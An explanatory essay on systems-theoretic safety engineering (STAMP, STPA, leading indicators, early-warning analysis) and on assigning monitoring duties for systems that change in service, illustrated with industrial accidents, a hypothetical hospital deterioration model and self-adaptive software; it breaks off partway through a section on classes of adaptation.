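# Assigning monitoring responsibilities for systems that adapt during operation

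## The safety control structure and the ways a system changes in use

A safety control structure is the arrangement of people, organisations and software that keeps a system within safe limits. For an airliner, it includes the brake computer, the autopilot, the flight crew, air traffic control, the airline's managers, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator, as well as the orders passed down and the reports passed up among them. Safety engineers use the idea to explain accidents and to decide who should monitor what. It matters most for systems that keep changing after they enter service, as aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and AI systems all do to some degree. Someone judged the system safe at a particular time, based on assumptions about how it behaves and where people use it. When its behaviour changes, someone has to notice, decide whether that judgement still holds, and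 have the authority to act.

### The control loop

The safety control structure is made of feedback loops like the one that runs a central-heating system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loop in four terms. A controller is any person, team or program that makes decisions about a process. It changes the process through control actions and receives information about it as feedback. Its process model is its belief about how the process works and what state the process is in. In a person, this is a mental model; in software, it consists of the stored values the program acts on. A thermostat needs only the current temperature, the target and a rule or two about heating, whereas air traffic control needs a model with many variables.

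A controller bases its decisions on its process model and has no other access to the process, so if the feedback is misleading, even a careful controller will make the wrong decision. In several industrial accidents, including Three Mile Island, the control room display showed that power had reached a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had moved.

Control loops can be arranged in levels, with one controller supervising another. In the handbook's aviation example, a brake controller pulses the brakes in a skid and applies them automatically on landing. The flight crew, one level up, chooses how to brake and sets up the controller. The crew is also responsible for monitoring the braking, switching the controller off if it malfunctions, and then braking by hand. To do this, the crew needs feedback in the cockpit that shows when the brake controller has a fault.

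Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, extends the control structure beyond the cockpit. Above the operators are operations managers, then company management, then regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts, and at the top the legislature. Laws, standards, policies and work procedures pass down this hierarchy, and audits, incident reports and notices of change pass up it. The organisations that develop the system and those that operate it have separate hierarchies, which need channels between them. A manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about operating conditions, and the customers have to report how the product behaves over its life. Each level also needs its own process model. A refinery manager should know the state of the safety equipment and of the workforce's training, while the head of the oil company needs a less detailed model that covers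 every site. The structure does not guarantee that people will comply, or that they will use the channels shown as arrows on a diagram of it.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on this foundation an account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its central claim is that accidents come from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. A safety constraint states what the system must always or never do to avoid a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when it meets the worst conditions in the surroundings. For example, two aircraft being too close together is a hazard, and the matching constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart.

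Most traditional safety analysis rests on an older view that treats an accident as a chain of failures. Moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Prevention then means making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between the links. This works well enough for tanks, but it is less useful for explaining the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, in which every part did what its designers had specified. The spacecraft's software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors on the landing legs would produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The software therefore treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines about forty metres above the surface.

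*A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, an April 2026 article by Leveson, examines a larger case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic device then closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it. The fault was in the design of the protective devices, which worked as intended.

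STAMP keeps component failure as one cause among several, so the two views overlap. Its weakness as a theory is that it defines control very broadly. Leveson counts physical design, procedures, management, regulation, culture and even self-interest as forms of control, so almost any accident will turn out to involve inadequate control, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. A fairer, practical test is whether using the model leads people to look in places that the failure view leaves out. Moerdijk and Mars Polar Lander suggest that it does, although an advocate of the model chose both cases. Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons between the hazard analysis built on STAMP and HAZOP, the method commonly used in the process industries.

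### Four sources of change

A safety control structure can later stop enforcing constraints that it enforced on the first day, even if no one decided to drop them. The change may start in any of four places.

The system may alter itself. In a modest case, an aircraft's computer switches the controls to another mode, and the pilot, who believes they are still in the old one, does something that would have been right a moment earlier. The designers had at least listed those modes in advance. Software that learns from new data, keeps a memory of past use or reconfigures itself can behave in ways that nobody listed, and the change may involve no human decision that a procedure could catch.

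A system's maker or owner may update it or replace a part. In 1998 controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun. One factor was a functional change to the procedure for spinning down the gyroscopes, which nobody had told the operators about.

A system's environment may change even if the system itself does not. The safety analysis of early implanted pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. That assumption stopped being true when doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children.

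Finally, the people and rules around the system may become less strict. In the early 1990s, American radar aircraft controlled the traffic in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their crews were supposed to hand off helicopters entering and leaving the zone, but over time they stopped doing so as they streamlined their own work. Gradually, the system stopped meeting the constraint that controllers should know where every aircraft in the zone was. In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters there.

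The sources combined in that accident. The fighters had received new jam-resistant radios and the helicopters had not, so the pilots could not talk to one another. Leveson borrows the term asynchronous evolution for this pattern, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

The natural time to review an update or a new component is when someone has to approve it, and most industries have "management of change" procedures that require such a review. Companies often skip these procedures. At Flixborough in England, a plant replaced a reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis, and an explosion followed. The other sources of change can happen without anyone's approval, so only someone with a standing duty to look for them will find them.

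### Why change defeats a monitor

A written monitoring duty specifies what to watch and what to do, but it seldom records the understanding of the system needed to interpret what is observed. For example, the flight crew is responsible for switching off the brake controller if it malfunctions. If an update changes how the controller pulses the brakes on a wet runway, the written duty stays the same and the crew performs it just as conscientiously, but their idea of a malfunction is still based on the old software. They may then switch off a healthy controller or trust a faulty one.

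Tests had once shown that the catalyst used at Shell's Moerdijk plant did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. During the restart, the operators saw pressure swings and alarms, which they took to be normal at that stage. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The altered catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, so the company had evidence against the assumption the Moerdijk plant was relying on.

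Feedback about a system can degrade as the system does. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, most likely to save money, and had raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to suit the warmer storage. Anyone responsible for responding to the alarm kept that responsibility, even though the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

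Controllers at higher levels are likely to have older information about the system. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that technology changes faster than management structures and that legislation lags further still; detailed safety rules in the United States typically took six to ten years to write. He also wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel". One common remedy is to delegate decisions to people who see the change sooner, but the upper levels must then state clearly what they want protected and find a way to measure whether the lower levels protect it.

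### Migration towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial risk, also offered an explanation of why people and rules relax that does not depend on carelessness. He pictured the people in an organisation as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Inside it they have room to choose how they do their jobs, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and they naturally look for the way of working that takes the least effort. Both pressures push them towards the boundary of safe performance.

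Layers of protection can hide the movement. When a plant has several defences against the same accident, the loss of one has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. How far one person can safely go then depends on which defences other people have already given up. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in 1987. Truck companies routinely sent excess loads, passenger numbers exceeded the limit, managers applied time pressure, and the company had moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments had each made sensible economies, but none of them could see the combined effect.

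Formal permission can drift in the same way. According to Leveson, by the time NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia, it was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

Rasmussen drew on court reports of the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrügge and Chernobyl. A sample made up of organisations that had accidents cannot show how many others drifted without harm or did not drift at all. The United States Navy's SUBSAFE programme appears to be one that did not drift. The Navy set it up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and as of Leveson's 2011 account it had since lost no submarine that met the programme's requirements. It waived the requirements once, in 1967, and lost that submarine within a year. A military programme with such strict discipline may be hard to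 copy, but its record is evidence against treating migration as inevitable.

Rasmussen had little faith in wider safety margins, because people adapt to them and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while the pressure behind them lasts. He thought it more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there. When the system itself adapts, somebody must also keep checking where that boundary is.

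### Operating, monitoring, and monitoring the monitors

Organisations often treat operating a system, monitoring it, and monitoring its monitors as one duty. Operating a system means running it for what it produces. Monitoring it means collecting specified feedback, judging it against a specified limit, and acting or alerting someone who can. Monitoring the monitors means checking that they still receive accurate information, that their limits still make sense, and that they can still act. One person may hold two of these duties, as when a pilot flies the aircraft and watches its automation, but the duties require different information and fail in different ways.

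At Moerdijk, the operators ran the restart. Management also appears to have relied on them to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the training or information to do so. In annual inspections, Dutch regulators confirmed that the company had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. Such inspections can confirm that a duty exists on paper, but they are unlikely to uncover an outdated process model like the one the plant's designers and operators shared.

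A duty can also go undone because each group thinks another is doing it. A Titan rocket failed to deliver its military satellite because of a typing error in the data that steered the rocket, and both were lost. Nobody was testing the software with the real data, because each group involved believed that another was.

Leveson therefore wants audits to cover the whole control structure, including senior management, under an independent group that ranks high enough to control them. She warns that outside firms may soften their findings to keep a customer. Companies also need to act on what audits find. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, a review of the plant noted most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide did not check that the plant corrected them. The checking also has to stop at some level. In Leveson's diagram, that level is the legislature, which learns about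 safety from government reports, hearings, lobbying and accidents, all of which are slow or late.

### Responsibility and blame

In this literature, responsibility means a duty to act, assigned before anything goes wrong. Leveson ties it to the control loop, in which the controller holds the responsibility, its authority is the set of control actions it can take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. A duty without matching authority and feedback is therefore defective from the start, whoever holds it.

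Blame concerns past events. Leveson calls it a legal or moral concept and says it does not belong in engineering, mainly because investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they find a candidate. At Moerdijk, they could have blamed the operators, who raised the heat when it was already too high and did not use the manual trip switches. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant, their work instructions were incomplete, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was climbing.

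Blame also damages feedback. When the California construction industry rewarded the workers who reported the fewest incidents, small accidents and near misses went unreported, and managers concluded that the sites were becoming safer. Leveson would still hold people accountable for ignoring the procedures that govern change, even when no accident results. She would therefore judge people on whether they carried out their assigned duties, provided they had the means to do so.

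## How monitoring duties are derived from hazards

Before an organisation can assign monitoring duties, it has to work out which ones it needs. Leveson prefers to start from the losses the organisation wants to prevent and work back to the information that particular people need, rather than start from the data it already has. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. Her method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis built on STAMP.

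### From a loss to a duty

A hypothetical hospital uses a computer model to estimate each ward patient's chance of becoming seriously worse within twelve hours, based on pulse, blood pressure and blood tests. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software alerts the nurse in charge. Every month the hospital's data team refits the model by recalculating its internal weights from the latest patient records, then puts the new version into use. The alerts look the same after a refit, but they may be for different patients.

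The derivation begins with a loss, in this case a patient dying or suffering lasting harm from a deterioration that staff could have treated. Because the hospital cannot control every contributing factor, such as how ill people are when they arrive, the analysts look for a hazard, which is a state the hospital can control. They choose a deteriorating patient going without clinical review. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that a nurse or doctor must review every deteriorating patient within an hour of the first measurable signs. A second hazard is that alerts come so often that nurses neglect their other patients. If the analysts omitted it, the hospital could satisfy the first constraint by lowering the threshold until almost every patient set off an alert.

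The analysts then draw the control structure and check that they can trace every constraint to the responsibilities of particular controllers. In this hospital, the nurse in charge reviews the patients and the data team produces the new versions. A clinical safety officer, a senior doctor who does not report to the data team, is responsible for keeping unsafe versions off the wards. Her control actions are approving a version, rolling back to the previous one, and putting the wards on extra manual observations.

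To choose correctly among these actions, the officer needs feedback that keeps her process model accurate. She has to know which version is running, which she can learn from a release notice. She also has to know how many deteriorating patients that version misses, which requires a list of patients who went to intensive care as emergencies, matched against the alerts. Regular test runs can show her whether the previous version would still work if she needed it.

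If nobody compiles the list of emergency transfers, the officer has the authority to roll back a bad version but no way to recognise one. The analysts found this unassigned monitoring duty by asking what a decision requires rather than what the hospital's computers record.

### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four types. A controller may fail to take an action that safety requires, take one that creates a hazard, take the right action at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. At Bhopal, the operators took the right action too late when they waited until after their tea break to investigate a reported leak. Analysts go through the four types for every control action in the structure. Each type reveals a different gap in the safety officer's decisions.

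Suppose the June version misses patients and the officer does not roll it back, probably because she does not know it is missing them. The model produces no alert for these patients, so the data team cannot find them by studying the alert log. Someone has to look for them among emergency transfers and deaths on the wards.

Rolling back to the previous version may itself create a hazard. If the laboratory has since changed the units in which it reports a blood test, that version will misread every result of the test. The hospital therefore needs someone to keep running the previous version on current data, a duty that is easy to overlook because that version is no longer in use.

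The officer may also act too late. If her committee reviews the model on the last Friday of each month, a version released on the first will have been in use for almost four weeks before she sees its results. Checks should follow the refits rather than the committee's calendar. If she withdraws the model before the wards have resumed manual observations, nobody will be watching the patients in between, so someone must first confirm that the wards are ready.

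Actions that last, such as the extra observations, can end too soon or go on too long. If the wards stop the observations before anyone has checked the replacement model, patients lose their protection. If the observations continue for months, tired nurses may begin to skip them. Hospitals are often careful about starting an emergency measure, but they also need to make someone responsible for deciding when to end it, under a stated condition.

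After listing the unsafe actions, the analysts work out how each could happen and how a correct action could fail to take effect. For example, the officer might order a rollback while one ward's server keeps running the new version, so she needs confirmation from the wards as well as from the person who carried out the order. Leveson applies the same reasoning to managers. A chief engineer responsible for technical standards might never write them, write inadequate ones, let them weaken under pressure, or fail to update them as needs change.

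### The responsibility table

The hospital can now write down its duties. Both the hospital and the limits in this table are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify each limit.

| Duty | Holder | Feedback | Limit | Authorised action | Deputy | Who checks the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review patients after an alert | Nurse in charge of the ward | Alerts and vital signs | 30 minutes after the alert | Examine the patient; call a doctor | Second nurse on the shift | Ward manager, from weekly response times |
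| Search for patients the model missed | Patient safety nurse | Daily list of emergency transfers and ward deaths, matched with alerts | More than three missed patients in a week | Alert the clinical safety officer the same day | Intensive care liaison nurse | Clinical safety officer, by rechecking 20 cases a month |
| Watch the number of alerts | Ward manager | Alerts per nurse per shift | More than six | Call in staff; tell the clinical safety officer | Deputy ward manager | Director of nursing, monthly |
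| Test each refitted version | Head of the data team | Results of the new version and the first approved version on the same recent patients | New version finds fewer deteriorating patients | Withhold the new version | Senior data scientist | Clinical safety officer, before each release |
| Keep the previous version usable | IT manager | Weekly run on current data | Any missing or misread input | Repair it; warn the clinical safety officer that she cannot roll back | IT engineer on call | Internal auditor, through two practice rollbacks a year |
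| Decide whether a version stays in use | Clinical safety officer | Reports from the other holders; confirmation from the wards | Any limit above exceeded | Roll back at once; start and end manual observations | Senior doctor on call | Medical director, every three months |

A duty is incomplete if any cell in its row is empty. Without a limit, for instance, the holder has to watch the system but is never required to act. The deputy needs the holder's authority as well as the holder's telephone, because a version may start to miss patients when the holder is off duty, such as on a Saturday night.

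Reading down the columns also shows that the clinical safety officer makes the final decision and checks two of the people whose reports she relies on. If she is overworked or too trusting, several safeguards weaken together, and a check every three months may be too slow to catch this. The data team tests each refit against the first version the hospital approved, because comparing it only with last month's version would let small losses accumulate.

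### The assumptions behind the duties

Even a complete table can become out of date. The patient safety nurse finds missed patients through emergency transfers, which works only while intensive care has beds. When intensive care is full, deteriorating patients stay on the wards, so the nurse's count of missed patients may fall while the danger to patients rises.

Leveson proposed her 2015 programme of leading indicators for failures of this sort. A leading indicator is an observation showing that an assumption behind the safety judgement is failing, before harm occurs. She identifies six kinds of assumption that matter for safety, each of which has a counterpart in the hospital:

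1. The analysts have found the hazards and the ways they could arise. In the hospital, they assumed that the model's main danger was missing patients or sending too many alerts.
2. The controls work well enough. The hospital relies on nurses being able to review a patient within thirty minutes.
3. People will operate the system as its designers expected, in the conditions they expected. Nurses might start to wait for an alert before taking a patient's pulse, which would deprive the model of its data.
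4. The development process is sound. The hospital assumes that the data team tests refits on patients whose records it did not use for fitting.
5. The safety control structure works as designed, so that the people in the table do perform their duties and reports do reach them.
6. The original judgements of vulnerability and severity still hold. A ward that begins to admit frailer patients has more to lose from each missed alert.

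Engineers usually deal with the first three, while the others concern management and organisation. The fifth covers the monitors, so the programme applies to those who hold the duties as well as the equipment they watch.

Leveson, for example, wrote down the assumptions behind the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) while taking part in its certification. TCAS is installed on most commercial aircraft and reads signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radios that report their altitude. If one of those aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend.

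TCAS must protect any two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. These rates are double those assumed for a single commercial aircraft, which flies at up to 600 knots and climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute. TCAS must also handle a traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would get no denser over the following twenty years.

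Faster aircraft would invalidate the assumed closing speed, and new ways of managing traffic could invalidate the assumed traffic density. Many TCAS calculations depend on these numbers. The specification links each assumption to the design decisions that rest on it, so engineers can find what they would need to recalculate. The density assumption also had, in effect, an expiry date, after which someone had to renew or replace it. Few written duties have one, though the hospital could easily add a review date to the limits in its table.

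Some of the assumptions are outside any manufacturer's control. TCAS cannot display an aircraft that has no working transponder, so it depends on national rules that require one. It also assumes that every aircraft has a legal identification number. National authorities issue these numbers, and Leveson concludes that an international agency has to monitor this assumption. A monitoring duty may therefore belong to an organisation that had no part in building the system.

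Controls introduce new assumptions. To avoid distracting pilots at critical moments, the designers let them switch to a mode that shows nearby traffic but suppresses instructions to climb or descend. They assumed that pilots would use this mode only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who stays in it afterwards loses much of the protection, so somebody should check how pilots use it. The hospital would have a similar duty if it let nurses silence alerts during an emergency.

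### Choosing indicators and giving them owners

No organisation can monitor every assumption continuously, so organisations usually choose which to monitor by estimating how likely each is to fail. Leveson distrusts such estimates. Boeing assumed that a lithium-ion battery problem on its 787 would occur once in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She proposes asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She concedes that plausibility stands in for likelihood, but thinks that choosing between possible and impossible leaves less room for error than relying on a spurious number.

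Almost any assumption could fail over a long enough life, so Leveson proposes ranking assumptions by the severity of the hazards they bear on and dealing with most of them through design. If a process enforces a constraint, an occasional check of that process may be enough. An early analysis of NASA's Independent Technical Authority identified 250 potential risks, most of which did not need continual assessment.

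For each indicator that remains, the organisation records the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it fails. The hospital's entry for intensive care might read as follows:

- **Assumption:** intensive care has room for deteriorating patients, so emergency transfers reveal those the model missed.
- **How to check:** count refused and delayed transfers.
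- **When to check:** every day, and whenever the hospital changes the number of beds.
- **Action if it fails:** after two refusals or delays in a week, the patient safety nurse searches the ward records directly.

A planned change in the number of beds is a signpost, Leveson's term for a foreseeable event for which the organisation has prepared a response. The daily count is meant to detect changes that nobody announces.

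She wants the action agreed in advance because people tend to dismiss warnings that conflict with their goals, a habit psychologists call defensive avoidance. After a bad week, the head of the data team might argue that four missed patients were unusual cases and that next month's refit will help. That argument is harder to make if the team accepted the limit and the response before it had a version to defend. People can still dispute the count or pressure whoever does the counting.

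Someone must also be responsible for checking each indicator and following up on the findings. Leveson adds that this responsibility may have to go to an independent organisation outside the project, away from managers with conflicting pressures. However, outsiders know less about the system and often depend on the project for their data. The hospital can reduce that dependence by having intensive care send its transfer list straight to the patient safety nurse, so that she doesn't have to ask the data team for evidence against its own model.

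Writing such a table for a whole country is harder. El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* that STPA, as currently applied, is mainly a design-time method and prescribes no monitoring during operation. Their alternative starts by listing everyone who influences road safety in the United Kingdom and the control actions and feedback that pass between them. For each control action and piece of feedback, analysts ask whether it will be available, timely and accurate, who has authority over it, and within what boundaries it is valid. The answers become assumptions that someone can supervise.

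One assumption is that a crashed car can always call the emergency services automatically. The indicators are the share of eligible crashes in which the car's data arrive and the rate of errors in processing the messages. The operations manager of the emergency call centre supervises both, and the corrective actions include training and regular audits. The method uses audits and records to check assumptions that no instrument can observe, such as whether staff are still competent. The example table links assumptions to supervisors and actions, but it lacks the numerical thresholds the method calls for. It also names no deputies and nobody to check the supervisors. El Badaoui and colleagues offer it as a demonstration of feasibility and report no results from its use on roads.

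### When two controllers share a process

Duties that look complete individually can still fail in combination. Leveson describes two ways this happens when several people or groups control the same process. Each may assume that another is acting, so nobody does, as with the Titan rocket whose real data nobody tested. They may also give conflicting commands, with effects none of them intended.

In the hospital, the data team might assume that the patient safety nurse looks for missed patients after a refit, while she assumes that the team's tests cover the first week. Both assumptions are reasonable, and either party would describe the arrangement as safe. Naming one of them as responsible in the table solves this, provided that the other has read it.

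Conflicting commands can occur even when everyone is alert. Suppose that the new version sends too many alerts. The data team raises the threshold, and the same afternoon the safety officer rolls back to the old version. Each step would have been sensible on its own, but together they leave the old model running with a threshold meant for the new one, and it misses patients it would have caught the day before. The hospital needs a rule about who may change what during a rollback, and someone to check that people follow it.

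The designers of TCAS had to plan for cases where an air traffic controller could tell a pilot to descend while TCAS told the same pilot to climb. They had no practical way to send the TCAS instruction to the controller's screen, so they decided that the pilot should follow it immediately while the co-pilot reported it by radio. The rule depended on airlines teaching it and on someone checking that they did. Leveson lists coordination problems among the factors in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. She recommends that when several controllers have similar responsibilities, designers record how they expect those controllers to coordinate and treat those expectations as further assumptions to monitor.

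### Awareness actions and the Cork trial

A monitor often cannot correct what it finds and can only tell someone who can. Ioannis Dokas and his colleagues made this a formal part of their analysis method, EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on STPA). It adds the awareness action, in which a controller that has noticed and understood a sign of danger warns other controllers inside or outside the system. The warning changes what those controllers believe about the process but does not change the process itself, as a control action would.

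The added steps run alongside STPA. Analysts decide who outside the system would need to know about a hazard, and which outsiders might notice it first. For each flaw they have identified, they specify what sensors or people must be able to perceive and which pattern of observations indicates the flaw. Finally, they write the warning into the controller's instructions, including who should receive it and what form it must take for the recipient to understand it.

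*Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* (2014), Dokas's report for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, describes a trial at a waterworks in Cork serving about 120,000 people. The analysts studied its chlorination process because there would normally be no later safeguard if disinfection failed. The manager was to alert the senior engineer and state agencies by email or telephone if three signs appeared together: the chlorine monitor and the flow meter both read zero, the water showed no disturbance where the chlorine should enter, and the measured result differed from the calculated one. A reading below zero on the chlorine monitor, which suggests a faulty sensor, required only a spoken warning to the staff. The plant also told nearby consumers what to do if their water tasted or smelled unusual.

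The analysis produced 43 warning signs, 37 of which were new to the plant's safety management system. Some were instrument readings, while others concerned people and paperwork, such as missing training records or a manager's additional working hours. The manager and staff judged 14 of the signs important enough to add to the system.

The staff accepted all 43 signs as genuine because they were already using them tacitly in their everyday work, so the signs were "new" only to the formal system. Writing them down is still useful, since an unwritten habit can be lost when the person who has it is absent or retires. But the trial did not measure whether the additions prevented any failures, and the staff's selection suggests they thought they needed fewer than 43. El Badaoui and colleagues also see the number of signs as a difficulty with the method.

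The same Irish project built a website through which plant caretakers, engineers, inspectors and health officers could share warnings. A waterworks in County Limerick tried it for six months. Users worried about receiving too much data and wanted caretakers' reports checked before others saw them, and some experts wondered whether a court might use the records after an outbreak. Use of the website declined, and the users suggested rewards or formal recognition for timely reports. The EPA report thus suggests that even when designers specify who should warn whom in an awareness action, people may stop sending the warnings.

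### What designers cannot foresee

Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, dispute that designers can settle such duties in advance. They argue that actual work differs from what planners imagine. Operators meet combinations of events that no analyst foresaw, and they often keep the system safe by adjusting to them. An organisation that holds its staff to a fixed list of duties may discourage these adjustments. On this view, a nurse who notices that alerts have stopped for patients on a new drug contributes more to safety than another duty in the table would.

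Leveson expects designers' beliefs to turn out wrong sometimes, and her programme assigns people to find out when they do. Assumption checking is meant to deal with unplanned change. If no indicator predicted an incident, Leveson wants the organisation to add the missing indicator and find out why it was missing, since the same fault in the process may have caused other assumptions to be overlooked.

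This reply works for assumptions that someone has written down. The outdated belief about the catalyst at Moerdijk could have been written down, and Leveson argues that an indicator tracking changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk. The reply works less well for beliefs so ordinary that nobody thinks to state them. The people running the programme may learn of these only after an incident, and the resilience engineers' objection still applies.

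The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. At Cork, analysts used a structured method to bring out knowledge that operators already had. The Limerick website showed caretakers a list of predefined warning signs beside a box for anything else. An engineer could pass an unlisted concern on to inspectors and health officers or hide it. The hospital could add a similar duty to its table by letting any nurse report something odd to the safety officer, who would have to answer within a day. Someone should then check which reports she sets aside, because unforeseen warnings are the most likely to look unimportant.

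### How well the method works

The case for deriving duties in this way rests more on argument and examples than on measured results. Leveson and Thomas stated in 2018 that in every comparison STPA had found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. In 2026 Leveson was more cautious about the published comparisons with HAZOP, in which analysts look for deviations from intended operating conditions. She said the comparisons often used very simple applications and matched experienced HAZOP teams against people new to STPA.

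She considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific of these comparisons. An experienced HAZOP team had examined the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions, but missed a requirement for cutting off a gas supply valve. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team received only the information available before the plant started up and knew nothing of the fire. It identified the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and time.

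That is good evidence that STPA can find flaws that a competent HAZOP misses, but it comes from one system and one incident. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to have co-written the study. The comparison covered the plant's design and did not test whether monitoring duties derived from STPA help people notice later changes, or whether organisations that assign them have fewer accidents.

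There is less evidence for the indicator programme. Leveson reports that documenting the TCAS assumptions did not take unreasonable effort, but she says this experience is not scientific proof. Serious accidents are rare, so a direct test would need many organisations and many years. A quicker test would check whether indicators chosen in advance gave warning before later incidents, and how often they gave false alarms. The Cork and British road studies checked neither.

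## What adaptation demands of those who monitor

In the hospital, the data team starts every refit, so at least one group of people knows that the model has changed. Other systems change their own settings while they run. A sensor network may reroute its messages around radio interference, or an underwater robot may alter its speed when a sensor slows down, without anyone approving the change. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to such systems and treats the software that makes the changes as a controller that can cause a hazard.

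### The managed and the managing system

A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the useful work, and the managing system changes the managed system's settings to meet goals that people set. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, illustrates this with an imaginary water heater. The managed system is a tank, a heating element and a controller that adjusts the heat to reach the temperature an operator has chosen. The managing system changes how strongly the controller reacts, so that when the operator raises the target temperature, the water reaches it within sixty seconds.

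The managing system works in a loop with four steps. A monitor collects measurements of the managed system and its surroundings. An analyser compares them with the goals and, if the system is not meeting a goal, proposes new settings, called adaptation options. A planner chooses an option and works out how to switch to it, and an executor makes the switch. All four share a store of knowledge, which holds models of the managed system, the environment and the goals. Engineers call this design MAPE-K, after the four steps and the knowledge. In STPA terms, each step is a controller and the store is their shared process model.

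An error in the store can therefore affect every step. If the heater's monitor records a change in the incoming water late, the analyser will propose settings for the old conditions. The planner and executor may then overheat the tank even if they work correctly.

Most earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems covered only the managed system, on the assumption that the managing system would make its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber point out that managing systems are usually complex software and can also fail. In one of their scenarios, a sensor on an underwater robot slows down and the managing system registers this correctly. But its stored model of how accuracy falls with speed is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the robot records bad data. In another, the goals of a sensor network conflict. The planner finds no settings that satisfy them all and produces no plan, so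 security staff never hear about an incident.

A managing system that learns can also become worse at its job. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) studies a network of 16 battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven. Stronger signals lose fewer messages but use more energy, and a learned model can predict which settings will keep both message loss and energy use low. As interference and traffic change, some settings begin to produce combinations of loss and energy use that were absent from the model's training data, and its predictions become less reliable. Gheibi and Weyns add a second learning layer that detects these new combinations, shows them to a person who ranks them, and then updates the model. Although the layer can detect a new trade-off, the people who use the network have to decide how much battery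 life to give up to avoid losing a message.

The managing system therefore needs its own monitor, which should have some information from outside the shared store. Otherwise, the monitor will check the managing system's decisions using data with the same errors that produced them. In the hospital, the data team and its refitting software act as the managing system. If the patient records contain mistakes, these may affect both the refit and the test of the refit. The patient safety nurse's list of emergency transfers provides a separate check because it comes from intensive care.

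### Four classes of adaptation

How much fresh judgement a change needs depends on what it can affect and how much the designers could establish in advance. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types on this basis. They call an adaptation safe only if both the new settings and the switch to them are safe. For the heater, the hazard is water leaving the tank above 90°C for more than two seconds.

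Type 0 adaptations do not affect any function that safety depends on. Suppose the heater has a separate safety device that measures the temperature of the outgoing water and, if it is too high, closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The managing system can then adjust the ordinary controller freely, as long as its changes cannot interfere with the safety device. Interference can be indirect. For example, a probe that requests measurements too often may leave a controller too little processor time for its critical tasks.

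A Type I adaptation affects safety, but the managing system chooses only among options that the designers have shown to be safe in all the conditions the system is meant for. The heater might have ten such controller settings, or it might have an unlimited number, such as every value within a range, if the designers' analysis covered the whole range.

The options in a Type II adaptation are also fixed in advance, but each is safe only under stated conditions. One of the heater's settings suits fast-flowing water below 2°C but might overheat warmer water. The 2022 definition required each successive change to narrow the permitted conditions. The 2023 paper also allows a system to return to an earlier setting if that setting's conditions hold again, so the managing system has to check those conditions each time.

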